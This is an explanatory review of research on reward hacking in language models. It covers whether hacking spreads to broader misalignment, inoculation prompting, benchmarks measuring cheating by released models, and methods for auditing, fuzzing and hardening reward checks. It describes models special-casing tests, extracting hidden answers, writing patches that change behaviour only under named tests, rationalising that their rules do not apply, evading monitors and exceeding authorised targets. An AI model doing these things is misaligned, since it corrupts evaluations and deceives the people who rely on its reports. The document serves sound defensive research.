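Yudelson and Ivanov found almost no misbehaviour beyond hacking, with scores close to zero on the six evaluations that MacDiarmid and colleagues had used. The only exception was Kimi, which sometimes failed the test about disrupting a monitor, but it had also done so before training. The researchers then tried to provoke wider misbehaviour by adding a prompt that called hacking a sign of a broken, misaligned model. Hacking dipped briefly and then recovered, and results on the other evaluations did not change.

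Both models became broadly misaligned after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates written examples, so they weren't immune. Yudelson and Ivanov think reinforcement learning taught them a set of tricks instead of a general disposition to misbehave. They acknowledge that longer or better-tuned training might have had a stronger effect, and that nearly all their environments involved software.

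They also describe a replication by the UK AI Security Institute, which gave the models knowledge of the hacks, as MacDiarmid and colleagues had. Models from two open families learned to hack consistently, but the wider misbehaviour was inconsistent. Even in the cases where it was most frequent, it averaged only about 4–12% across the evaluations and varied greatly between seeds.

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested whether character training would stop a model from learning to hack. They taught GPT-OSS 20B a constitution, a written set of rules that included never gaming an evaluation, and then trained it on some of Yudelson and Ivanov's environments. Without character training, the model's hacking rate on short problems with contradictory tests rose from 3% to 38%. The character-trained models also learned to hack, and mixing in questions that rewarded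 following the constitution, about a quarter of each training step, didn't reduce the hacking.

Some effects of the character training persisted. On text tasks unlike the coding environments, the character-trained models still hacked about half as often as the original model after the same training. Extreme misalignment stayed near zero in every model. One model lied more on an honesty test, but lying also increased after training on bug-fixing tasks that were not deliberately made hackable, so hacking may not be the cause. Model monitors caught fewer of the character-trained models' hacks on repository tasks.

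Khursheed and colleagues also rewarded harmful answers directly, but only when the request was written as a maths problem. GPT-OSS 20B's rate of seriously harmful answers to such requests rose from 8% to 82% in 60 steps. Character-trained models reached about the same level after 120 steps. In 92% of their harmful answers, these models argued in their reasoning that their rules did not apply, for example because a shiv was "just a small weapon". This shows how a model can find reasons to ignore rules it has learned, but the experiment rewarded harm explicitly, whereas a flawed test suite rewards wrong programs by accident.

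### Learning hacks by imitation

In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025) used supervised fine-tuning to train a model on examples of an assistant exploiting the way its answers are scored. Each task states its grading method, which is easy to game. One task, for example, asks for a thank-you note and scores it by counting phrases such as "grateful".

According to Yudelson and Ivanov, the hacking spread to more realistic tasks and more serious hacks, and some of the models became misaligned in other ways. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) describe a control for this dataset in which fine-tuning on very similar examples without the hacks did not produce broad misalignment, so the hacks themselves seem responsible.

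This table compares the imitation study with the reinforcement learning ones and shows where the hacks came from.

| Study | Training | Source of the hacks | Misbehaviour beyond hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacDiarmid and colleagues | Reinforcement learning in Anthropic's coding environments | Documents or prompt | Strong and consistent |
| Jose and Stastny | Reinforcement learning on incorrect tests | Prompt, plus documents in some runs | Clear increase |
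| Yudelson and Ivanov | Reinforcement learning in deliberately hackable environments | The model's own attempts | Almost none |
| Khursheed and colleagues | Reinforcement learning in a subset of those environments | The model's own attempts | Little, and no extreme cases |
| Taylor and colleagues | Supervised fine-tuning | Training examples | In some models |

In these studies, broad misalignment appeared only when researchers had supplied the hacks or knowledge of them. That may be why it appeared, but the studies also used different models and environments, which could explain the pattern instead. None of them shows what happens when a model finds an accidental loophole during ordinary training.

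### Why permission to hack might limit the damage

Inoculation prompting may make a model hack less once prompts no longer ask it to hack, or it may not reduce the hacking but stop it from leading to other misbehaviour.

Tan and colleagues illustrated this selectivity by training GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and entirely in capital letters. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to the training prompts, the model later answered in English but still often used capitals.

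Their explanation is that the instruction makes the behaviour less surprising, so training has less reason to change the model as a whole. A simplified calculation shows how this could work. Suppose one adjustable score *z* determines the probability *p* of a hacked answer, with *p* = 1/(1 + e<sup>−z</sup>). Supervised fine-tuning increases log *p*, and the gradient is

$$\frac{d \log p}{dz} = 1 - p$$

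Suppose the model would hack 2% of the time without the instruction and 95% of the time with it. The initial gradient towards hacking is then 0.98 without the instruction and 0.05 with it, so the instruction reduces the gradient by about 95%.

Tan and colleagues tested whether the meaning of the prompt matters. A prompt that described subtle errors in the model's code prevented broad misalignment from training on insecure code, while a similarly worded prompt that mentioned no errors did not. They also taught a model a made-up association between a name and a behaviour. A prompt containing the name worked as an inoculation only after the model had learned it.

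In another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on hacking itself. They fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on Python solutions that hard-coded the visible test's answer. In the inoculated version, the prompt asked for code that works on the provided test and fails elsewhere. With two of four such prompts, the trained model solved more problems correctly than it had before fine-tuning, even though every training example was a hack. It probably got better at code syntax and following instructions while learning less of the hacking. Prompts unrelated to hacking worked much worse.

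Wichers and colleagues suggest choosing the inoculation prompt that makes the model misbehave most before training. In four settings, the correlation between that misbehavior and the prompt's later success was 0.57 to 0.90. But the rule failed for Qwen2-7B, because none of the prompts made it hack before training, although they did work as inoculations. This is hard to reconcile with the explanation based on surprise, unless the prompts raised the probability of hacking by too little to see in samples. A small change in wording can also matter. In a test of excessive agreement with users, changing "Behave as if" to "Respond as if" made one prompt much less effective.

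The explanation is also less direct for reinforcement learning, where the prompt affects which outputs the model produces. A prompt that permits hacking makes hacks appear sooner, so training can reinforce them sooner. In Countdown-Code, models hacked almost every problem while the inoculation prompt was present. One possible explanation is that hacking is no longer disobedient when the designer has allowed it, so the model is less likely to associate it with other bad behaviour.

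Inoculation prompting has had mixed but promising results in reinforcement learning. According to Jose and Stastny, MacDiarmid and colleagues found it the most reliable of their measures. In Jose and Stastny's own experiment, inoculated models learned to hack but scored about the same on misalignment as models that had never learned to. The UK AI Security Institute found no measurable benefit in its replication, though there was much less misalignment to prevent.

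Good results on standard tests may also be misleading. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models with inoculation prompts and found that they behaved well on ordinary questions. Misbehaviour returned when the test prompt resembled the training prompt, even if the test prompt was harmless or said the opposite of the training prompt. These experiments used supervised fine-tuning. Having the model learn from its own outputs, as in reinforcement learning, reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. Including reasoning in the examples did not eliminate it either.

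Diluting bad examples with good ones had the same weakness. When 20% of GPT-4o's fine-tuning examples contained insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of its answers to general questions were misaligned. When it was prompted to format its answers as Python strings, the rate was 22.3%. This is a reason to be cautious about any experiment that finds no broad misalignment, especially if the test questions look nothing like the training tasks.

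### How often do released models hack?

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, measure hacking by making coding tasks impossible to complete honestly. They change the tests to contradict the written instructions and tell the model to follow the instructions. If the task is to compute a median, for example, a changed test might require 3 for the list [1, 2, 3, 4], whose median is 2.5. A model that passes must have special-cased that list or found another way around the test, so the pass rate measures how often the model cheats.

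They either change one expected answer or add a test that contradicts an existing one. GPT-5 passed 76% of repository tasks with a single changed answer, but only 2.9% of short programming problems altered the same way. The next table shows how much the pass rate on tasks with contradictory tests depends on the set-up.

| Set-up | GPT-5 | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Short problems, loosest prompt | Over 85% | Over 85% |
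| Short problems, strictest prompt | 1% | 33% |
| Repository tasks, strict prompt | 54% | 49% |
| Repository tasks, strict prompt and an option to stop | 9% | 12% |

The strictest prompt told the model to stop and explain if a test was flawed. The loosest prompt told it to follow the specification and pass all the tests, which is impossible when they conflict, so some of the "cheating" under that prompt could be an attempt to obey the instruction to pass the tests. The option to stop, which let a model ask for human help and end the task, helped the OpenAI models greatly but Claude Opus 4.1 much less.

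Hiding the tests cut cheating to near zero but lowered performance on the original tasks. Making the tests read-only preserved performance but didn't stop exploits that don't modify the test file. Letting a model resubmit after a failure raised the average cheating rate from 33% to 38%.

These numbers measure how a finished model behaves in a particular set-up. They don't show that its training reward caused the behaviour, and changing the prompt alone can move the rate from over 85% to 1%. To identify the cause, researchers need to compare models before and after training, preferably with a control run with the loopholes closed. The rise from 3% to 38% that Khursheed and colleagues observed is therefore much better evidence about the effect of rewards than a high rate in a commercial model with an undisclosed training history.

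Developers now publish similar tests of their own models. *Reward Hacking*, an independent summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model's hacking rate on impossible coding problems fell from 37.5% to 20.0% when the prompt discouraged hacking. Claude Opus 4.6's rate fell from 45.0% to 37.5%. On impossible tasks that involve operating a computer through its screen, the prompt lowered Mythos Preview's rate from 13.3% to 3.8%, but Opus 4.6's rate was higher with the prompt (31.6%) than without it (24.0%).

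Hacking can also make it hard to measure what a model can do. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, estimates a model's "time horizon", or how long a skilled person would take on tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic agent set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it used intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests.

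| How METR treats detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts it as failure, the usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although the model's behaviour is the same in every row. Counting cheating as failure could underestimate the model, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR considers none of the three numbers robust, and notes that prompts and task wording can also affect how often a model cheats.

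After OpenAI agents attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI built an evaluation of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, while OpenAI's next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, never did.

That is encouraging, but a rate of zero on one evaluation doesn't mean a model never hacks. An update to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that a lack of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings. METR had raised a related concern about Sol, whose misbehaviour was at least easy to see. If later models misbehave much less often, evaluators will have to work out whether the models have improved or learned to avoid detection.

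## How can a reward be checked before and during training?

A designer can test a reward before training by running the check on outputs whose correctness is already known, as Rai and colleagues did for SQL. The procedure has five steps:

1. Collect correct outputs, realistic wrong outputs and deliberate exploits.
2. Run the check on all of them, and measure false positives and false negatives separately.
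3. Repair the check.
4. Measure again on fresh cases that played no part in the repair.
5. During training, compare the reward with a stricter check that doesn't affect the updates.

The correct outputs should solve the task in different ways, because a check that accepts the reference solution may reject a less common one. The designer can get realistic wrong outputs by making small changes to a correct program or by collecting the starting model's mistakes. The designer can write the exploits by hand or have a model search for them.

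The table shows a hypothetical audit of a code reward, using 300 correct programs, 300 realistic wrong programs and 100 exploits. The last column uses new sets of the same sizes.

| Programs | Accepted before repair | Accepted after repair, same cases | Accepted after repair, fresh cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 291 (97%) | 288 (96%) | 276 (92%) |
| Realistic wrong | 60 (20%) | 6 (2%) | 24 (8%) |
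| Exploits | 40 (40%) | 0 | 5 (5%) |

The repair looks better on the old cases because the designer wrote it with those cases in mind. Overall accuracy on fresh cases rises from 84% to 92%, even though the check now rejects 24 of 300 correct programs, up from 9.

The effect on training also depends on how often the model succeeds. If *p* is the share of correct outputs, the share of rewarded outputs that are wrong is

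$$\frac{\text{FPR}\,(1-p)}{\text{FPR}\,(1-p) + \text{TPR}\,p}$$

If the model's wrong outputs resemble the realistic ones in the audit, the repaired check's error rates on fresh cases imply that 8% of rewarded outputs are wrong when the model solves half of the problems, and 44% are wrong when it solves a tenth.

### What zero errors in *n* trials establishes

A check that makes no errors in an audit may still have a substantial error rate. If the true rate is *q*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent trials is (1 − *q*)<sup>n</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of *q* at which this chance falls to 5%:

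$$(1-q)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends this "rule of three" for samples larger than 30.

| Trials without an error | Exact upper bound | 3/*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53% | 75% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
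| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The bound holds only if the trials are a fair sample. In the invented audit, the repaired check accepted none of the original 100 exploits, but that doesn't show the rate is below 3%, because the designer had used those exploits to repair it.

The trials must also be independent. Rai and colleagues reported no rejections among 2,847 correct queries, which gives an upper bound of about 0.1% on the rate of wrong rejections if each query counts as a trial. But their questions come from only 18 templates. For predicting the rate on new kinds of question, each template is closer to a single trial, and zero failures in 18 trials gives an upper bound of about 15%.

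Small samples can make individual tasks look safer than they are. Zhang's audit of MBPP predicted well which exercises would reward disputed programs, but it missed three, one per model family, on which more than half of the rewarded programs were later disputed. The audit had found no disputed programs on these exercises because the base model had passed the original tests only once or a few times in 16 samples. For the exercise with four passing samples, Zhang gives an upper bound of 60% on the share of disputed programs, which is higher than the table's 53% because it comes from a two-sided interval.

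Even a large, fair sample shows only how the model behaved before training, and an exploit too rare to appear in the audit can still spread later. A designer therefore has to search for weaknesses directly as well as sample the model's outputs.

### Fuzzing the check

Fuzzing means feeding a program many generated inputs to find ones it mishandles. Fuzzing a reward check means generating possible model outputs and looking for wrong ones that the check accepts. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) applies this method to checks for arithmetic questions, tool calls written in JSON (a structured text format) and short Python functions.

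Ray wrote a buggy check and a strict check for each task and ran both on the same generated outputs, which included contradictory answers, calls to the wrong tool, and programs that printed the expected result instead of returning it. Ray then added the missing rules one at a time.

| Task | Original check, and wrong outputs accepted | After each added rule |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Takes the first number it finds: 83% | Require a marked final answer: 23%. Reject contradictions: 23%. Compare numbers more tightly: 0% |
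| Tool calls | Looks only for the required fields: 87% | Check the tool's name: 75%. Check the values: 37%. Reject extra fields: 25%. Reject duplicate fields: 12%. Allow no surrounding text: 0% |
| Python | Accepts printed text as an answer: 55% | Require the right return value: 26%. Add hidden tests: 0% |

Ray planted the bugs and designed the outputs to trigger them, so these percentages are weak evidence of how often real checks fail. The stepwise comparison is more useful because it shows which rule removes which errors. For example, rejecting contradictions made no difference once the check required a marked final answer.

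The sets for tool calls and Python contained no correct outputs. A check that rejected everything would have scored a perfect 0% on both, so an audit needs correct outputs too. Ray's test of jsonschema, a library for validating JSON, had a similar problem. The library accepted none of 80 wrong tool calls, but Ray points out that this was only because it couldn't parse any of them.

Ray also tested math-verify, an existing checker for mathematical answers, which accepted 10 of 60 wrong outputs. All ten contained the right number but did not mark it as the final answer. Accepting them is an error only if the task requires the answer to be marked.

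Ray then searched for outputs that earn reward with two simple methods. The first repeatedly kept and altered high-scoring templates, and the second was a small policy-gradient learner with one adjustable score per template. On arithmetic with the buggy check, the first method reached an average reward of 0.97, but the strict check accepted only 15% of the outputs. When the strict check was used as the reward, the average reward equaled the share of outputs that the strict check accepted.

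In another experiment, two queries to the buggy check found an exploit in 94 of 100 arithmetic trials and 98 of 100 tool-call trials. These rates are high mostly because Ray had put so many exploits in the pool. If 87% of the possible outputs are exploits, two random guesses find at least one 98% of the time. None of these experiments trained a language model, so they don't show how quickly one would find the same bugs.

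### Attacking real software tasks

In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) looked for weaknesses in existing tests. The first version, from June 2026, reported that 25–28.5% of the audited tasks in SWE-bench Verified and R2E-Gym accept a wrong patch. Rajan has since corrected this overcount, which is an easy mistake to make in an audit.

The main sample was 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks from two projects, astropy and Django. For each task, Claude Sonnet 4 was given the bug report, the tests and the first 30 lines of the reference fix, and generated up to three patches meant to pass the tests without fixing the bug. At least one patch passed on 14 tasks (28.6%), but on three of these, the only passing patches were copies of the reference fix with trivial differences in wording.

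To remove such cases, Rajan compared each passing patch with the reference fix, first as text and then by running both on 6 to 12 inputs. A task now counts as hackable only if a passing patch behaves differently from the reference, which is true of 11 of the 49 tasks (22.4%). One wrong patch checked which functions had called it and changed its behavior only during two named tests.

| Attacker | Hackable tasks | Hackable on an input the bug report describes |
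|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, average of three runs | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, without the reference fix | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The rate depends heavily on the attacker, so it means little unless the attacker is named. The last column is a stricter measure, because a patch that differs from the reference on an unrelated input may be a valid alternative. In R2E-Gym, between 2 and 4 of the 16 usable tasks were hackable. The range is wide because Rajan had not kept the full exploit files and could judge the exploits only from their descriptions.

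A hackable task doesn't necessarily reward many wrong patches in practice. Rajan also examined 873 patches from the training data of an open coding model, SWE-agent-LM-32B, all from attempts selected because they passed the tests. On an input that the bug report describes, 19.4% behaved differently from the reference fix, and a model reviewer classified 6.9% of the 873 as wrong. It classified most of the other differences as harmless, such as changes in formatting. No person labelled these cases, and a second model classified somewhat more of them as wrong, so the true figure is uncertain.

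Rajan tried to confirm the audit using public results from 134 coding models. The models' solve rate was 28.6 points higher on the tasks that Claude Sonnet 5.5 could hack than on other tasks of similar difficulty. But most of this gap arose because the hackable tasks were ones that a model could pass at all. A high pass rate on the tasks an audit flags is therefore weak evidence that the audit found real loopholes.

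Failed attacks are also weak evidence of a sound check. Rajan gave an agent an hour to cheat on each of 61 scientific computing tasks, and it succeeded on none. By the rule of three, this attacker would succeed on at most about 5% of similar tasks. Rajan then corrupted the reference outputs for 40 tasks in simple ways, such as rescaling values or replacing them with "not a number". Five of the 40 graders accepted wrong outputs, and the agent had tried and failed to cheat on four of those five tasks. An attacker looks for shortcuts that a model might take, so it can miss errors that the grader never checks for.

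### Why a repair needs to be run

A new test closes a loophole if a correct program passes it and the exploit fails it. Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 write tests for the SWE-bench tasks and used a model to judge whether each test blocked its exploit. Rajan later ran the tests to check those judgments.

Many of the tests were broken. In one run, 65 of 105 failed on the reference fix, for reasons such as a wrong import or a misunderstanding of what the function should do. Training with these tests would penalize correct solutions.

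Across four versions of the repair process, the judge marked a test as blocking its exploit 92 times. Execution could check 61 of these verdicts, and 30 of those 61 were wrong.

| What happened when Rajan ran the test | Verdicts |
|---|---|
| Passed on the reference fix and failed on the exploit, as the judge had said | 31 |
| Failed on the reference fix | 14 |
| Passed on both, so it blocked nothing | 16 |

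Running each test on the reference fix first and discarding any that fail removes the 14 errors in the second row. The judge was still wrong on 16 of 42 verdicts in the runs that used this check. In the run without it, the judge marked 7 of 8 hackable tasks as repaired, but execution confirmed only 1.

The repair process also had faults that raised no error message. A rerun had overwritten the file of exploits, so three of the four versions wrote tests against the wrong patches. Rajan found this only by running the tests on the verified exploits.

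The approach worked much better once tests were selected by running them. Rajan obtained a working test for 290 of 324 wrong patches in SWE-agent-LM-32B's training data. But each test was shown only to accept one correct program, the reference fix, and to reject one wrong patch. In 15 of the cases that the reviewer had called harmless, the model's patch followed the bug report more closely than the reference did, and a test modelled on the reference could reject such a patch.

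Even careful human repair can leave tasks hackable. The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro, another set of software tasks, spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or removing 480 of its 731 tasks. Claude Sonnet 5.5 then hacked 23 of 100 sampled tasks in at most two attempts per task, one without the tests and one with them. One of its patches was a table of answers to the 16 queries used in the tests.

### Alternating attack and repair

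Closing one loophole often leaves others open, so Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) automated the cycle of finding and closing them in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*. A "hacker" model tries to pass the check without doing the task. A "fixer" model changes the check to reject the exploit, and a "solver" then attempts the task honestly. If the solver fails, the system discards the change. The loop ends when the hacker finds no more exploits or the budget runs out.

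Zhong and colleagues had three models attack 1,968 command-line tasks and found that 323 (16%) were hackable. A later paper by some of the same researchers counts the same 3,632 successful attacks as affecting 409 of 1,860 tasks (22%). The reported rate can therefore differ substantially depending on how researchers count tasks.

Zhong and colleagues tested the loop on KernelBench, where models write fast programs for graphics processors, and on Terminal Bench, a set of command-line tasks. Gemini 3 Flash acted as both hacker and fixer and could read the check's code while attacking. The stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro then tested the result.

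| Share that passed the check | KernelBench, before | KernelBench, after | Terminal Bench, before | Terminal Bench, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks using published exploits | 62% | 0% | 50% | 39% |
| Attacks without hints | 76% | 0% | 39% | 17% |
| Honest attempts | 98% | 98% | 76% | 65% |

The zeros for KernelBench are not fully conclusive. Zhong and colleagues generated the attacks once and scored the same programs against every version of the check, so the attacker could not adapt to the repairs.

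The 98% in the KernelBench column also required an extra step. To save computation, the researchers had replaced the solver with a single reference program. That program never used the standard method for loading custom GPU code, so the fixer blocked that method along with the exploits, and the mistake went unnoticed. The final check rejected every honest attempt until the researchers had the fixer relax two of its rules.

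On Terminal Bench, Zhong and colleagues interpret the fall from 76% to 65% as a loss of legitimate solutions. In one case, the new tests rejected programs that solved a regression problem by adding a standard regularisation term. But the honest attempts had only passed the old check, and nobody confirmed that they were all correct, so part of the fall may come from the stricter check rejecting wrong programs.

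In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) improved the loop in two ways. They first moved the grader into a separate environment that receives only the files the task should produce. They also required each repair to pass three tests: a review of the change, a rerun of known legitimate solutions, and a new attempt by a solver that hasn't seen the check or the reference.

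The new attempt caught mistakes that the reruns missed. On one task, a repair accepted all 11 stored solutions but would have broken a new solution that needed an extra file. Without the three tests, the share of honest attempts that passed fell to 71.2%.

The next table shows the results on 102 Terminal Bench tasks. GPT-5.6 Luna, a weaker model, did the repairs, and Claude Opus 5 tested them with new attacks at each stage.

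| Attempts by Claude Opus 5 that passed | Original | Grader isolated | After the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks without hints | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Attacks using published exploits | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| Attacks with the grader's code visible | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |
| Honest attempts | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |

This is good evidence that a weaker model can make a check harder for a stronger one to exploit. But nearly two-thirds of attacks still worked when Opus 5 could read the grader, and that rate was still falling when the loop stopped after 15 rounds. A model in training usually can't read the grader, but it gets thousands of scored attempts and may learn from them some of what the grader checks. The risk in training could therefore be higher than 12.1%.

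Zeng and colleagues left training a model on the repaired checks to future work. Repeating the loop during training could help, because new attacks would come from a hacker as capable as the model being trained.

### Tracking the gap during training

Once training starts, the designer can log the reward and the stricter check's score on a sample of outputs, as Rai and colleagues recommend for SQL. The designer shouldn't use the stricter check to choose the final model, because the check would then no longer be an independent measure.

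The raw gap between the pass rates under the reward and under the stricter check can be misleading because it grows with the reward's pass rate. Suppose 15% of rewarded outputs fail the stricter check throughout training, and the stricter check accepts nothing that the reward rejects. The gap is then 15% of the reward's pass rate, so it widens as that rate rises even though the share of rewarded outputs that fail stays the same.

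| | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs that earn reward | 30% | 60% |
| Outputs that pass the stricter check | 25.5% | 51% |
| Gap | 4.5 points | 9 points |
| Share of rewarded outputs that fail the stricter check | 15% | 15% |

The gap doubles even though the model is no more likely than before to earn its reward with a wrong output. A rise in the last row would be a clearer sign that the model is learning to exploit the check.

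The measured gap between the reward and the stricter check also has sampling error. If 40 of 500 sampled outputs earn reward but fail the stricter check, the gap is 8 points, give or take about 2.4. A later measurement of 10 points could easily be chance, while 14 points probably isn't. Outputs for the same prompt tend to resemble each other, so the real uncertainty is larger than 2.4 points.

When the gap grows, the designer should read some of the outputs on which the checks disagree. The stricter check may be wrong, as Zhang found for about half of the disputed programs on MBPP. The designer can add new exploits to the audit set, along with correct programs that the stricter check rejected, which serve as tests for false negatives. A flat gap is less informative, because an exploit that passes both checks doesn't widen it.

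### How many training runs are enough?

An audit can't show which of two checks trains the better model. Comparing them takes several training runs, since one of three seeds reversed the result in Rai and colleagues' SQL experiment.

A few runs can establish little about which of two rewards is better. If the rewards are equally good, each pair of runs is as likely to favour one as the other, so the chance that all *n* pairs favour a particular reward chosen in advance is 1/2<sup>n</sup>. With three pairs this is 12.5%, so even a unanimous result isn't strong evidence by this test. With five pairs it is 3.1%.

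A test that accounts for the size of each difference can be more sensitive, but small effects remain hard to detect. Even with five seeds per reward, Zhang could not reliably detect differences smaller than about 1.5 points on unseen exercises.
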